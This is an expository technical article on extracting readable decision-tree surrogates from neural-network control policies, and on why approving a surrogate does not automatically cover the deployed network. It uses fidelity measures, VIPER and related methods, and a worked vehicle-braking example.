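# Approving a surrogate explanation while deploying the original learned policy

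## Learned policies, readable copies and the object a reviewer approves

A policy is a rule that maps each state a system can be in to an action. Engineers once wrote such rules by hand. For many control problems they now train a neural network to supply the rule, often by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward for good results. The trained network may work well but be nearly unreadable, which is a problem when someone has to approve it before it steers a vehicle or switches a power line. One response is to fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the network's behaviour and give reviewers that to read. The surrogate may be a decision tree, a rule set or a short program. In some designs, reviewers approve the surrogate but engineers deploy the original network. Whether the approval also covers the network depends on how closely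 the two models agree, and in which states.

### States, runs and a braking vehicle

In a simple example, a vehicle approaches a fixed obstacle. Its state is the information on which the next decision depends, here its speed v in metres per second and its distance to the obstacle in metres. A policy assigns one of two actions, brake or carry on, to every combination of speed and distance. A run is the sequence of alternating states and actions in one complete approach. The horizon, H, is the number of decisions in a run. If a controller decides ten times a second during a twenty-second approach, H = 200.

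The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) lists its four parts: the states, the actions, a reward for each pair of state and action, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after the policy acts. The policy operates in a closed loop, meaning that each action changes the state it must respond to next.

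This has a consequence that matters a good deal later on. The state distribution, or how often each state occurs when a given policy runs in a given environment, depends on the policy itself. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, write it as a recursion. With μₜ(s) for the probability of being in state s at step t, π for the policy and P(s′, a, s) for the probability that action a in state s′ leads to state s,

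μₜ(s) = Σ μₜ₋₁(s′) · P(s′, π(s′), s),

where the sum runs over all previous states s′. Averaging μₜ over the H steps of a run gives the state distribution. Since π sits inside the formula, a change of policy changes the distribution even when the road, the vehicle and the obstacle stay the same. A cautious policy that starts to brake at 60 metres will almost never meet the state "20 m/s, 15 metres away". A policy that brakes late may meet it on every approach. Test data that engineers collect while one policy drives are a sample of that policy's states, and another policy may spend its time elsewhere. Small faults can also add up: Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, warn that a policy can pass a local robustness check at every single step and still end in an unsafe state after a long run.

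A property is a precise requirement on behaviour. For the vehicle it will be this: brake no later than v²/10 metres from the obstacle. (That is the stopping distance at a steady deceleration of 5 m/s².)

Now suppose that engineers have trained a very small network for the job. It brakes when the distance is at most

ReLU(2v − 10) + ReLU(2v − 30).

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, x), which returns x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies this function. Large networks contain thousands of these units, but this network has two. The first contributes nothing up to 5 m/s, then adds two metres of braking distance for every extra metre per second. The second starts contributing above 15 m/s and doubles the slope.

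The engineers also fit a decision tree to the network. A decision tree is a flowchart of simple tests, read from the top down to an end point, or leaf, that holds the answer. The tree for the vehicle has one test, whether v is at most 10. If it is, the answer is to brake at 10 metres; otherwise, the answer is to brake at 40 metres. Both models come from data on speeds between 0 and 20 m/s.

| Speed (m/s) | Required braking distance, v²/10 (m) | Network (m) | Surrogate tree (m) |
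|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 22.5 | 20 | 40 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Plotted against speed, the required braking distance is a parabola, the network's output is a line that bends upwards twice, and the tree's output is a single step. Both models return a braking distance even at 25 or 30 m/s, which are off-distribution speeds, meaning they are absent or rare in the data used for fitting.

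### Why a tree is easier to review

A person can check a network of two units by hand. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a more typical network to control a simulated electricity grid. It has two hidden layers (layers between the input and output) of 256 neurons each, and the connections between those two layers alone have 65,536 weights. The decision tree they fitted to this network has 199 nodes, 100 of them leaves, and reaches every decision in at most 18 tests.

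The number of weights is only part of the problem. Craven (1996) notes in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* that a single weight is usually easy to understand. But the effect of one input on the output may depend on the values of other inputs, so a reviewer usually cannot determine the effect of speed, for example, without also determining the effects of the other inputs. Hidden units are just as hard to interpret, because a concept that a specialist would recognise often corresponds to a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. The reviewer also has no design document to consult because, as Mazouni and colleagues put it, the logic is learned and not coded, so no engineer wrote a particular line to meet a particular requirement.

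Software can do some of the checking that people cannot. At its most basic, a verifier checks whether any state in a given region leads the network to a forbidden action. Marzari and colleagues note that doing this exactly is NP-hard, and that the worst-case work grows exponentially with the number of non-linear units. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Each is either off (output zero) or on, and the network is a different linear formula for each pattern of on and off. Only three patterns ever occur in the braking network, but a network with 512 units has 2⁵¹² conceivable patterns. Good solvers can rule out most of them in bulk, but this isn't guaranteed. Checking whole runs is harder still, since the verifier must also follow the environment from step to step.

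Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a short list of threshold tests, and the action is the same throughout the region those tests define. A reviewer who wants to know whether the grid controller ever takes a certain action can check all 100 leaves. This makes the tree a much better starting point, although proving something about whole runs still requires a model of the environment, and a tree with thousands of leaves is also hard to read.

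### Three ways to use an approved tree

Distillation means training a simpler model on the outputs of a more complex one. In the basic version, engineers run the network, record each state and the network's action, and fit the tree to the record. They then report the tree's fidelity, which is the share of tested states in which the tree and the network output the same action. Reviewers read the tree and approve it. Designs differ in what happens next, and the differences are easy to miss because the paperwork can look identical.

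| Arrangement | Model the reviewer reads | Model that acts in service | Result of a poor copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the tree, deploy the tree | Tree | Tree | Performance may suffer, but the approval still describes the running system |
| Approve the tree, deploy the network | Tree | Network | The approval describes a system that nobody runs |
| Approve the tree, let it overrule the network | Tree | Network, except where the tree replaces its action | The tree may step in often |

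In the first arrangement, the network is used only to produce the tree that will be deployed. Dmitruka and Freivalds intend their tree to be the controller, and VIPER, the extraction algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, also produces trees that are meant to run. In the third arrangement, the tree is a kind of shield, a run-time component that replaces a network's action when that action would take the system outside a region proved safe.

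The second arrangement is the subject here. Farooq and Iqbal (2026) use it for simulated drones in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, where they verify properties on the trees and then claim them for the networks. Unlike the first arrangement, it needs a step called transfer, which goes from "the surrogate has the property" to "the network has the property".

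Designers take on the extra step mostly for performance. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, compared networks with trees on four classification tasks, and the networks were more accurate on all four. In predicting heart disease, the network was right on 84.5% of test cases, and a tree learned directly from the patient data was right on 71.0%. A tree distilled from the network reached 81.8%. Distillation closed most of the gap in this case, but a designer who wants the remaining 2.7 percentage points has to keep using the network.

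That motive is weaker than it looks in some settings. In a power grid simulation, the distilled tree kept the grid running for 4,728 steps on average, compared with 3,884 for the neural network it imitated. One reason Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest is that their neural network had not finished learning. Where a result like this holds up, the tree can replace the neural network, and the question of transfer doesn't arise. Deploying the tree seems worth trying before anyone argues for the second arrangement.

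The other attraction of a surrogate is that it provides a document to file. In *Explainability Solution Space*, Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026) considered a European bank's fraud detector, which scores about 4.2 million card transactions a day. The model in service is an ensemble of 250 trees, in practice as opaque as a neural network. They recommend fitting a single decision tree to the ensemble every week for the bank's audit and regulatory files, while the ensemble continues to block payments. Two other methods would explain individual decisions.

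The recommendation comes from rating five explanation techniques from 1 to 5 on several qualities and combining the ratings into scores for different audiences. The ratings are based on judgements from the literature rather than measurements at the bank. The compliance score is 0.6 times auditability plus 0.4 times traceability, and the surrogate tree gets the maximum. Fidelity to the deployed model counts only in the score for developers, so a surrogate that matched the ensemble badly would get the same compliance score as one that matched it perfectly. A readable file helps an auditor, but this scoring rule treats the file's accuracy as irrelevant to the auditor, which seems backwards to me.

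### Rule extraction since the 1980s

Work on re-expressing networks as rules predates the current interest in reinforcement learning, and Craven reviews roughly its first decade. In 1988, Saito and Nakano published a method that searched through candidate rules of the form "if these features are present and those are absent, the network predicts this class". With n yes-or-no features there are 3ⁿ such rules, because each feature can appear in a rule, appear negated or be missing from it. Twenty features give about 3.5 billion. Saito and Nakano therefore capped the length of the rules, so their procedure could accept a rule that was too general, one that did not hold for the network.

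Gallant's later test solved that problem. It fixed the inputs that a rule mentioned, let all the others range over every permitted value, and carried the resulting intervals through the network to the output. A rule passed only if the output was certain. The test never accepted a false rule, though it could reject true ones. In 1995, Thrun used linear programming to tighten the intervals. Rules that passed either test were true of the network itself, so there was no need to check separately whether they transferred to it.

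But searches of this kind scaled poorly with the number of inputs, and Craven and Shavlik had found that methods restricted to simple "and" rules typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand. Their own algorithm, TREPAN, treated the network as a black box instead of proving rules about it. It queried the network with large numbers of real and artificial examples and fitted a tree of at most 15 internal nodes to the answers. Fidelity on test data ranged from 85.7% to 95.9% across the four tasks. A copy can perform a task well without matching the original closely. On the DNA analysis task with the lowest fidelity, the tree classified 87.6% of cases correctly but agreed with the network on 85.7%.

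TREPAN needed only the network's outputs, so the same procedure could in principle copy any opaque model. Osbert Bastani, Carolyn Kim and Hamsa Bastani followed this approach in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), which fits one decision tree to a whole black-box model. Such a tree is a global surrogate, whereas a local surrogate imitates the model only near a single case.

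Craven had also tried TREPAN on a controller. Crites and Barto had trained a network to dispatch four lifts in a simulated ten-storey building, deciding for each car whether to stop at the next floor or continue. Craven let the network run the lifts for 30 simulated hours, recorded 16,623 pairs of state and action, and obtained a tree with four internal nodes. The tree agreed with the network in 89.4% of states under the traffic pattern of the training data, and in 90.8% and 91.9% under two patterns with upward traffic added. Most disagreements occurred in states where the network rated stopping and continuing about equally. This is somewhat reassuring, but all three figures come from states recorded while the network, not the tree, was dispatching the lifts.

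## How a tree is extracted from a network and how agreement is measured

For the lifts, Craven fitted a tree to recordings of the network at work, a method called behaviour cloning. When the tree itself takes control, one wrong action can lead to a state that the network would have avoided. The recordings contain nothing similar, so the tree is more likely to go wrong again. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard worst case. Suppose the tree picks a different action from the network in a share ε of the states on the network's runs, and the penalty at each step is at most 1. Over a run of H decisions, the tree's total penalty can then exceed the network's by as much as H²ε. One factor of H is the number of chances to make an error, and the other is the number of steps that a single error can spoil. With H = 200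 and one error per thousand states, the extra penalty can reach 40, out of a maximum of 200 for the whole run.

In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It lets the copy drive, records where the copy ends up, and looks up what the network would have done there. VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues published in 2018, adapts this idea to decision trees. (Exact conversion of a network into a tree is also possible, but for networks of realistic size the result is usually far too large to read.)

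### VIPER step by step

VIPER needs a trained network and a simulator. It keeps a growing table of states, each with the network's action, and goes through N rounds of the following:

1. Run the current policy M times and record the states it visits. In the first round the current policy is the network, and after that it is the latest tree.
2. Label each recorded state with the action the network takes there.
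3. Add these labelled states to the ones from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training sample from the table, picking a state more often if a wrong action there could cost more.
5. Fit a decision tree to the sample.

After the last round, VIPER evaluates the N trees and returns the best one. Step 5 fits each tree with CART, a standard algorithm from 1984. CART tries every threshold on every feature, keeps the split that best separates the network's actions, and repeats this within each of the two resulting groups until it reaches a size limit.

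Step 4 is what VIPER adds to DAgger, and it relies on two quantities. V(s) is the total reward to expect from state s to the end of the run if the network makes every decision. Q(s, a) is the same total if the first action is a and the network decides everything afterwards. The loss from taking action a in state s is

loss(s, a) = V(s) − Q(s, a),

which is zero when a is the network's own action. VIPER weights each state by the loss of the worst action there:

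weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), taking the minimum over all actions a.

In the braking example, suppose the penalty is 100 points for a crash and 1 point for a moment of needless braking. Ninety metres from the obstacle, the worst mistake is to brake for a tenth of a second, so the weight is about 1. At the last point where the vehicle can still stop, the worst mistake is to carry on, so the weight is about 100. The second state will appear about a hundred times as often in the training sample, so getting it wrong will add much more to the training error that CART is designed to reduce.

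Many networks don't have a Q. For example, the common policy gradient methods can produce a network that outputs only a probability for each action. Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of that probability in place of Q. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), which uses VIPER as a baseline, weights each state by the margin between the network's scores for its top two actions. That margin measures how strongly the network favors its top action rather than how bad a mistake would be, so it can be small in a dangerous state. A tree labelled "VIPER" in a recent paper may therefore not have been trained with the 2018 weighting.

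### What the performance bound covers

Added up along the tree's own runs, the loss equals how much less reward the tree gets than the network. Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the value V of the next state, so each loss is, on average, V of the current state minus the reward minus V of the next state. In the sum, every V cancels except the first, which leaves the network's expected total reward from the start minus the total the tree received.

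Bastani and colleagues build their main theorem on this. Write J for the negative of a policy's expected total reward, so that lower is better. With probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of the N extracted policies satisfies

J(copy) ≤ J(network) + H · ε_N + remainder.

Here ε_N is the lowest average weighted error that any policy of the permitted kind achieves on the collected states, and the remainder stays roughly constant as H grows. The corresponding bound for plain DAgger has u · H · ε_N as its middle term, where ε_N is now an unweighted error and u is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose. In cart-pole, a standard test in which a controller pushes a cart left and right to balance a pole, one bad push can lose the reward from the rest of the run, so u grows with H and the term grows with H². VIPER's bound avoids this growth only if the tree is accurate in the critical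 states, because its ε_N weights errors by how much reward they can lose.

The guarantee is weaker in practice than it looks. The number of rounds it requires grows with H², where H is the number of decisions in a run. For 200 decisions, H² is 40,000, but VIPER's Pong tree came from 80 rounds. The proof also assumes a convex loss, in which every local minimum is a global minimum, and the loss for decision trees isn't convex. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is a heuristic for trees. The theorem is a good argument for the weighting, but it doesn't guarantee how well any particular tree will perform. It also doesn't bound disagreement with the network, since a tree could earn the same reward through quite different actions.

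### Small trees that play well

The trees did well in the experiments, and some were tiny.

| Task | Network's score | Tree's score | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (maximum 200) | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Simplified Pong (maximum 250) | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Atari Pong (maximum 21) | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

The cart-pole tree contains a single test. For Atari Pong, the network worked from screen images, while the tree received seven numbers computed from them, such as the ball's position and speed. Plain DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same perfect score, about ten times as many as the VIPER tree. The extra nodes slow verification. Bastani and colleagues measured how far a Pong state could shift before the controller's action changed, which took under 3 seconds per state for the VIPER tree and 36 to 40 seconds for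 the DAgger tree. For a comparable network, the neural network verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on each of four states and timed out on a fifth after an hour.

All of these checks concern the tree, because VIPER's tree is the controller. In simplified Pong, where a wall replaces the opponent, Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that the tree never loses. The solver instead found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. They added one node to the tree, ran the solver again and obtained the proof. The original network didn't have this fault, and they note that they had no way of knowing whether it had others. The proof covers only the repaired tree. (The cart-pole proof is narrower still. It covers the first ten time steps, using a linear approximation of the physics.)

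### What later methods changed

VIPER is eight years old but remains a common baseline. One line of later work changed how the tree learns from mistakes. VIPER weights each state as if any wrong action there were the worst one. Dpic, the method of Li and colleagues, gives each action its own cost and uses those costs to choose the tree's tests. It also learns only from states on the network's own runs. Li and colleagues object that VIPER's added data may shape the tree with states the network never reaches. In Pong, with tree size capped at 80, Dpic roughly matched VIPER's reward while visiting states much more like the network's. On a measure where zero means identical state distributions, Dpic scored 0.087 and VIPER 0.345. VIPER without the added data also produced a tree that visited states similar to the network's, but its reward was −7.6, compared with 21 for the full method.

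Another change was to reward agreement directly. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that VIPER's loss is based on reward and never explicitly measures agreement. Their method subtracts a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows as the tree's action probabilities move further from the network's. In a StarCraft II battle with three marines on each side, their trees agreed with the network on 89.3% of decisions, compared with 66.0% for VIPER's.

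Others have changed the form of the copy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that MoËT, which combines several trees, beat VIPER on fidelity and reward. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) allows slanted tests, which compare a combination of features with a threshold. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) cuts a distilled tree back step by step and records the reward after each cut, so that a designer can see how much reward is lost as the tree gets simpler. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, found that no single format gave the best trade-off between interpretability and performance on every task.

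The most relevant change for approval is in the tree's purpose. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses DAgger to distil a tree only to explain the agent's behaviour. But DAgger and VIPER collect states from the tree's own runs because they are designed to produce a tree that will take control. If the network stays in control, some of the tree's limited leaves cover states that only the tree would reach. A tree meant to describe the network should concentrate on the states the network reaches, as Dpic does.

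### Trees that branch over possible futures

VIPER's tree is meant to cover every state, whereas Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, build a tree for one starting state. Every node in a local policy tree is an action, not just the leaves as in VIPER, and the branches below each node lead to the actions that may come next. The result resembles a conditional plan. In their computer security example, the plan is to keep scanning one part of the network and to clean a workstation only after a scan has found malware on it.

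The algorithm starts with many simulated copies of the starting state, say 2,000, at the root of the tree. It applies the network's action to every copy and simulates one step, which leaves the copies in different states because the outcomes are random. It then groups the copies by the action the network takes in each new state, and each group becomes a node. To keep the tree narrow, the algorithm first tries a single group, which forces the most common action on all copies, and adds up how much worse that is by the network's estimates. If the total exceeds a set limit, it tries two groups, then three, up to a maximum. It then repeats the process for the next step. Each node shows the probability that a run will reach it.

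Mern and colleagues tested this on a simulated vaccination campaign in which a network chose the order of the cities. The network scored −149.8 on average and the trees −152.2, a loss of 1.6%. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, lost 23%. The tree also revealed a strategy that nobody could have read from the weights: the policy favoured cities where many people were still susceptible over the most heavily infected ones. This gave the vaccine time to work. Randomness makes the trees less accurate. In a small grid world, the tree lost nothing when every move went as intended and 4.4% when one move in ten was random.

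These scores come from a network that, at each step after the first, could choose only among the actions the tree listed as possible next steps. Without that restriction, a local tree is an incomplete forecast of what the network will do. The vaccination trees stopped growing at any node with fewer than 250 of the 2,000 copies, so they show where a future with less than a one-in-eight chance begins but not how it continues. A safety reviewer is likely to care most about those futures. The approval also applies to only one starting state, so a new situation needs a new tree and a new review. That suits a campaign planned once a month much better than a vehicle that makes ten decisions a second.

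### Fidelity depends on the states tested

The usual evidence that a global tree resembles the network is fidelity, the share of tested states in which both choose the same action. Farooq and Iqbal measure it this way, as do Qian and Zhao in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025). When actions are continuous quantities, such as a steering angle, exact matches are rare. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) and *ORCAID* (2026), a method for extracting rules from controllers of this kind, therefore use the mean squared difference between the two outputs. In Li and colleagues' Pong comparison, fidelity means the similarity of the state distributions. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on measuring the quality of explanations, sorted their metrics into 41 groups and found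 no agreed standard, so a reviewer who receives a fidelity figure should first ask for the formula.

Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees reach 97.9% agreement on 20,000 held-out state-action pairs. Most of the effort went into the inputs. Trees fitted to the drones' raw observations reached only 78.2%, and the rest of the gain came from hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target. Agreement also rose with the depth limit, from 91.2% at 10 levels to 97.9% at 15 levels, with about 1,800 tests per tree, and 98.3% at 20 levels, with about 4,200.

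The definition does not specify where the tested states come from, and the braking example shows how much this matters. At any speed, the tree and the network disagree at distances between their braking distances. At 15 m/s, the tree brakes from 40 metres and the network from 20, so they disagree between 20 and 40 metres. On a plot of distance against speed, the disagreements fill the area between the two braking-distance curves.

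| Speeds (m/s) | Tree brakes at (m) | Network brakes at (m) | Area of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| 5 to 10 | 10 | 0, rising to 10 | 25 |
| 10 to 15 | 40 | 10, rising to 20 | 125 |
| 15 to 20 | 40 | 20, rising to 40 | 50 |
| Total | | | 250 |

Suppose the engineers spread their tests evenly over speeds from 0 to 20 m/s and distances from 0 to 100 metres. The tested area is 20 × 100 = 2,000, the disagreement is 250 ÷ 2,000 = 12.5%, and the fidelity is 87.5%. If they test out to 500 metres instead, the area is 10,000, the disagreement falls to 2.5% and the fidelity rises to 97.5%. If they stop at 50 metres, it is 75%. The two controllers are the same in all three cases. The longer range only adds states in which the obstacle is so far away that both carry on. (None of these figures covers speeds above 20 m/s.)

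Researchers often make choices like this, and often for good reasons. In their power grid study, Dmitruka and Freivalds kept only states in which the most heavily loaded line was above 85% of its limit, so that calm states wouldn't dominate the fitting. High fidelity on such data tends to be harder to achieve than on data from ordinary operation, and more informative about the decisions that matter. At the other extreme, *ReShap* (2026), which reports fidelity for several kinds of surrogate on Atari games, leaves out one result each for MsPacman and RoadRunner because the recorded runs contained fewer than two distinct actions. A surrogate that always chose the single recorded action would have had 100% fidelity on those runs.

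When the network stays in operation, the natural choice is to measure agreement on the states it encounters where it will work. Liu and colleagues come close by averaging agreement over states from the network's runs, but in a simulator. The choice is different for a tree that will replace the network. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree closely tracked the forces chosen by a pole-balancing network on the same recorded states. When the tree ran by itself, it switched rapidly between a few force levels, and the pole swung back and forth between two angles. The pole didn't fall, but a reviewer could not have predicted the swinging from the agreement on recorded states.

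### Fidelity counts every disagreement alike

In the braking example, a rule that never brakes has the same fidelity as the tree, 87.5% on the shorter range and 97.5% on the longer one. The rule disagrees with the network exactly where the network brakes. That region is the area under the network's curve, which is 100 for speeds from 5 to 15 m/s and 150 for speeds from 15 to 20 m/s, or 250 in all. Yet the tree errs only by braking earlier than the network does, while the rule that never brakes drives into the obstacle every time.

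Bastani and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Their example amounts to a corridor, here with 199 cells numbered from −99 to 99. A run starts in cell 0 and can last up to 300 steps. An opening below cell −98 leads to a prize worth 300. Cell 99 holds a prize worth 299.5, and cell −99 holds nothing. The network follows the optimal policy, which is to walk left to cell −98 and step down. We can compare two very simple copies of this policy.

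| Policy | Decisions that match the network's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Network | | 300 |
| Always go left | 99 of 100 | 0 |
| Always go right | 1 of 100 | 299.5 |

The first copy makes one mistake, walking past the opening, and gets zero reward as a result. The second does the opposite of the network at almost every step but loses only half a point of reward. Lengthening the corridor can bring the first copy's fidelity arbitrarily close to 100% without raising its reward.

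The loss V(s) − Q(s, a) ranks the two copies correctly. For the copy that always goes left, it is 300 at cell −98 and zero everywhere else. For the other, it is zero until the last step into cell 99, where it is 0.5, because until then there is still time to turn round and collect the larger prize. VIPER's weight is less discriminating because it depends only on the worst action in each cell. Stepping down anywhere except at the opening ends the run with nothing, so every cell before the ends of the corridor has the same worst action and the same weight, 300. Resampling by that weight would still favour the copy that always goes left, whereas Dpic's separate penalty for each action would favour the better copy.

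Experiments show the same pattern in milder form. Qian and Zhao fitted simple models to networks that play Atari games. In MsPacman, one copy matched its network in 82.9% of states but played badly. In RoadRunner, another matched in only 54.7% of states but outscored its network. In Liu and colleagues' hardest StarCraft II task, with eight marines on each side, three models had nearly the same fidelity but very different win rates. A VIPER tree agreed with the network on 76.5% of decisions and won 0.7% of its games. A DAgger tree agreed on 76.7% and won 22.8%. A support vector machine, another type of classifier, agreed on 76.9% and won 78.8% when trained with Liu and colleagues' method.

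A tree's high score doesn't make up for low fidelity if the network is what will be deployed. The RoadRunner tree may be worth deploying itself, but it chooses a different action from the network almost half the time, so reading it is a poor way to learn what the network does. To approve the network based on a tree, reviewers need to know that the two agree in the states where a different action would change the outcome, and they can't tell this from one overall percentage.

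Farooq and Iqbal also examine where the tree and network disagree. Of the 2.1% of decisions on which the two policies differ, 68% occur in crowded regions with at least three other drones in communication range. Only 7% occur within two grid cells of another drone, where a collision is close. Farooq and Iqbal offer this to explain why the tree and network have such similar collision results. How reassuring this is depends on how common those close encounters are. If they make up 7% of the tested states, the tree matches the network as often there as it does overall. If they make up 1%, the tree disagrees with the network in about 15% of them, seven times the overall rate.

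## Where copy and network diverge

The drone trees that Farooq and Iqbal tested disagree with their networks mostly in crowded regions. Some pattern of this kind is likely in any copy, because a tree divides the states into boxes and gives one fixed answer per box, while a ReLU network joins sloping pieces. Many disagreements follow from this difference. Others come from the inputs that engineers chose for the tree, or from what happens after a first mismatch. Some disagreements lower the fidelity measured on ordinary test data, but others appear only when the system meets conditions that the data lacked.

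### Steps against slopes

Each test in an ordinary decision tree compares one input with one threshold. On a plot of distance against speed, such a test is a vertical or horizontal line. At speeds above 5 m/s, the braking network's boundary slopes, so a tree can only approximate it in steps.

A tree with more steps follows the network more closely. Suppose the engineers replace the one-test tree with one that has 16 leaves, one for speeds up to 5 m/s and another for each metre per second above that, with each step set at the middle height of the stretch of boundary it covers. Between 0 and 20 m/s, the tree's boundary is then never more than 2 metres from the network's. The area of disagreement falls from 250 to 10, and fidelity on the test range out to 100 metres rises from 87.5% to 99.5%. But halving the remaining error takes about twice as many leaves, and extra inputs multiply the number.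 If a boundary slopes in five inputs, ten steps in each of four directions make 10,000 boxes.

*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) describes a type of network, built from ReLU units, in which M neurons can represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, even one with slanted tests. Ten neurons can represent a tree with 1,024 leaves, and thirty can represent one with about a billion.

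Engineers can reduce the problem by choosing better inputs. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, the pole-balancing tree receives an extra input, the pole's angle plus a constant times its angular velocity. A threshold on that sum is a slanted line on a plot of angle against angular velocity, and a tree at most seven tests deep was enough. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* isolates the effect of input choice by fitting the same two tree algorithms to a grid puzzle with a key and a door, once on absolute coordinates and once on positions relative to the agent. Checking whether the key is to the agent's left takes one test in relative coordinates but a series of tests in absolute ones.

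### Small regions

CART chooses the split that removes the most error over the whole sample, so a small region gets its own leaf late or never. Suppose a larger braking network has a fault and never brakes between 19.5 and 20 m/s. The one-test tree still returns 40 metres there. The fault lowers fidelity from 87.5% to 86.5% when the engineers test distances out to 100 metres, and by only 0.2 percentage points when they test out to 500 metres. A reviewer of the tree would see a controller that brakes at 40 metres at every speed above 10 m/s, and would not learn that between 19.5 and 20 m/s the vehicle hits the obstacle without slowing down.

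VIPER's weighting doesn't help here and may make things worse. The method weights each state by how much worse the worst action is than the one the network chooses. In the faulty band the network chooses the worst action, so with accurate values the weight is zero and VIPER never draws these states for training. Omitting them makes sense if the tree will replace the network, since copying a fatal mistake has no benefit, but if reviewers will read the tree as a description of the network, these are the states they most need to know about.

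A copy can also match the original less well for groups that aren't small. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) compares how closely simple copies of classifiers, including sparse decision trees, match the original for different subgroups of people. The gaps in fidelity range from 0 to 13.5%, and gaps remain even when the original's training data contain equal numbers from each group.

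### Inputs the tree does not receive

Suppose the braking network also receives a reading of road grip and brakes earlier on wet roads, but the engineers leave that reading out of the tree. The tree must then give the same answer for a wet road and a dry road when speed and distance are the same, and more data or more leaves won't change this. The tree's fidelity to the network may still be high if only one approach in ten is on a wet road, but it drops in a rainy month even though neither model has changed.

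*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) analyses a similar case, in which the original network receives the full state and the copy receives only partial observations. A longer history of observations lets the copy make up for the missing information when the environment is deterministic, but when it is random, an error can remain however long the history is, and it compounds from step to step.

A copy's limited memory can also make it diverge from the network. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extracts controllers with a small, fixed memory from networks trained for environments whose dynamics are uncertain. On the harder tasks, the gap between the network's performance and the extracted controller's worst-case value was very large with every extraction method tested.

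Test data can also fail to reveal that the copy is missing an input. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) give a minimal example in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*. The original model answers yes when input x₂ is at least zero, and the copy answers yes when x₁ is at least zero. As long as the two inputs move together, fidelity is 100%. If they become independent, and each is positive half the time, fidelity falls to 50%.

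### Fixed output levels

A steering angle or a motor force can take any value in a range, but a tree has only one output per leaf. The pole-balancing tree is at most seven tests deep, so it has at most 128 leaves and can produce at most 128 different forces. As the pole straightens, the network reduces its force smoothly towards zero. The tree applies the same force until an input crosses a threshold. By then the pole has gone too far and the tree pushes back, which causes the rapid switching described earlier. The tree still kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test runs, but the switching could wear out real hardware. A reviewer might reject the tree for this fault, which the network doesn't have.

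The error can also make the network look better than it is. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a network to drive a simulated racing car and then searched for a short program that imitated it. The program steered much more smoothly than the network. The standard deviation of its steering commands was 0.13 on the easier of two tracks and 0.25 on the harder one, compared with 0.60 and 0.90 for the network. Verma and colleagues also proved a form of smoothness for one of their programs, showing that its steering command changes by less than 0.11 if the car's recent position readings barely change. They intended the program to do the driving, so their proof covers the running controller. If a team had approved the program because of that proof but let the network drive, the proof would not have applied to the network, whose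 steering varied about four times as much.

### How one disagreement changes a run

At 20 m/s, the one-test braking tree and the original two-unit network both begin to brake at 40 metres, exactly the required distance. If we ignore the tenth of a second between decisions, the tree keeps braking all the way and the vehicle stops just in time.

When a steadily braking vehicle has slowed to 19 m/s, it is 36.1 metres from the obstacle. At that speed the network brakes only within 36 metres, so it releases the brake. The two controllers started with the same action in the same state, and this first clear disagreement comes from a difference of ten centimetres. The network then brakes on and off along its own sloping boundary and reaches 15 m/s with 20 metres left. Stopping from that speed takes 22.5 metres, so the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s.

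Verma and colleagues searched for programs that could copy a driving network. When they fitted the programs only to states from the network's own laps, twelve hours of searching produced none that could finish a lap on either track. After they added states from the program's own laps, as DAgger does, the search found programs that finished on both.

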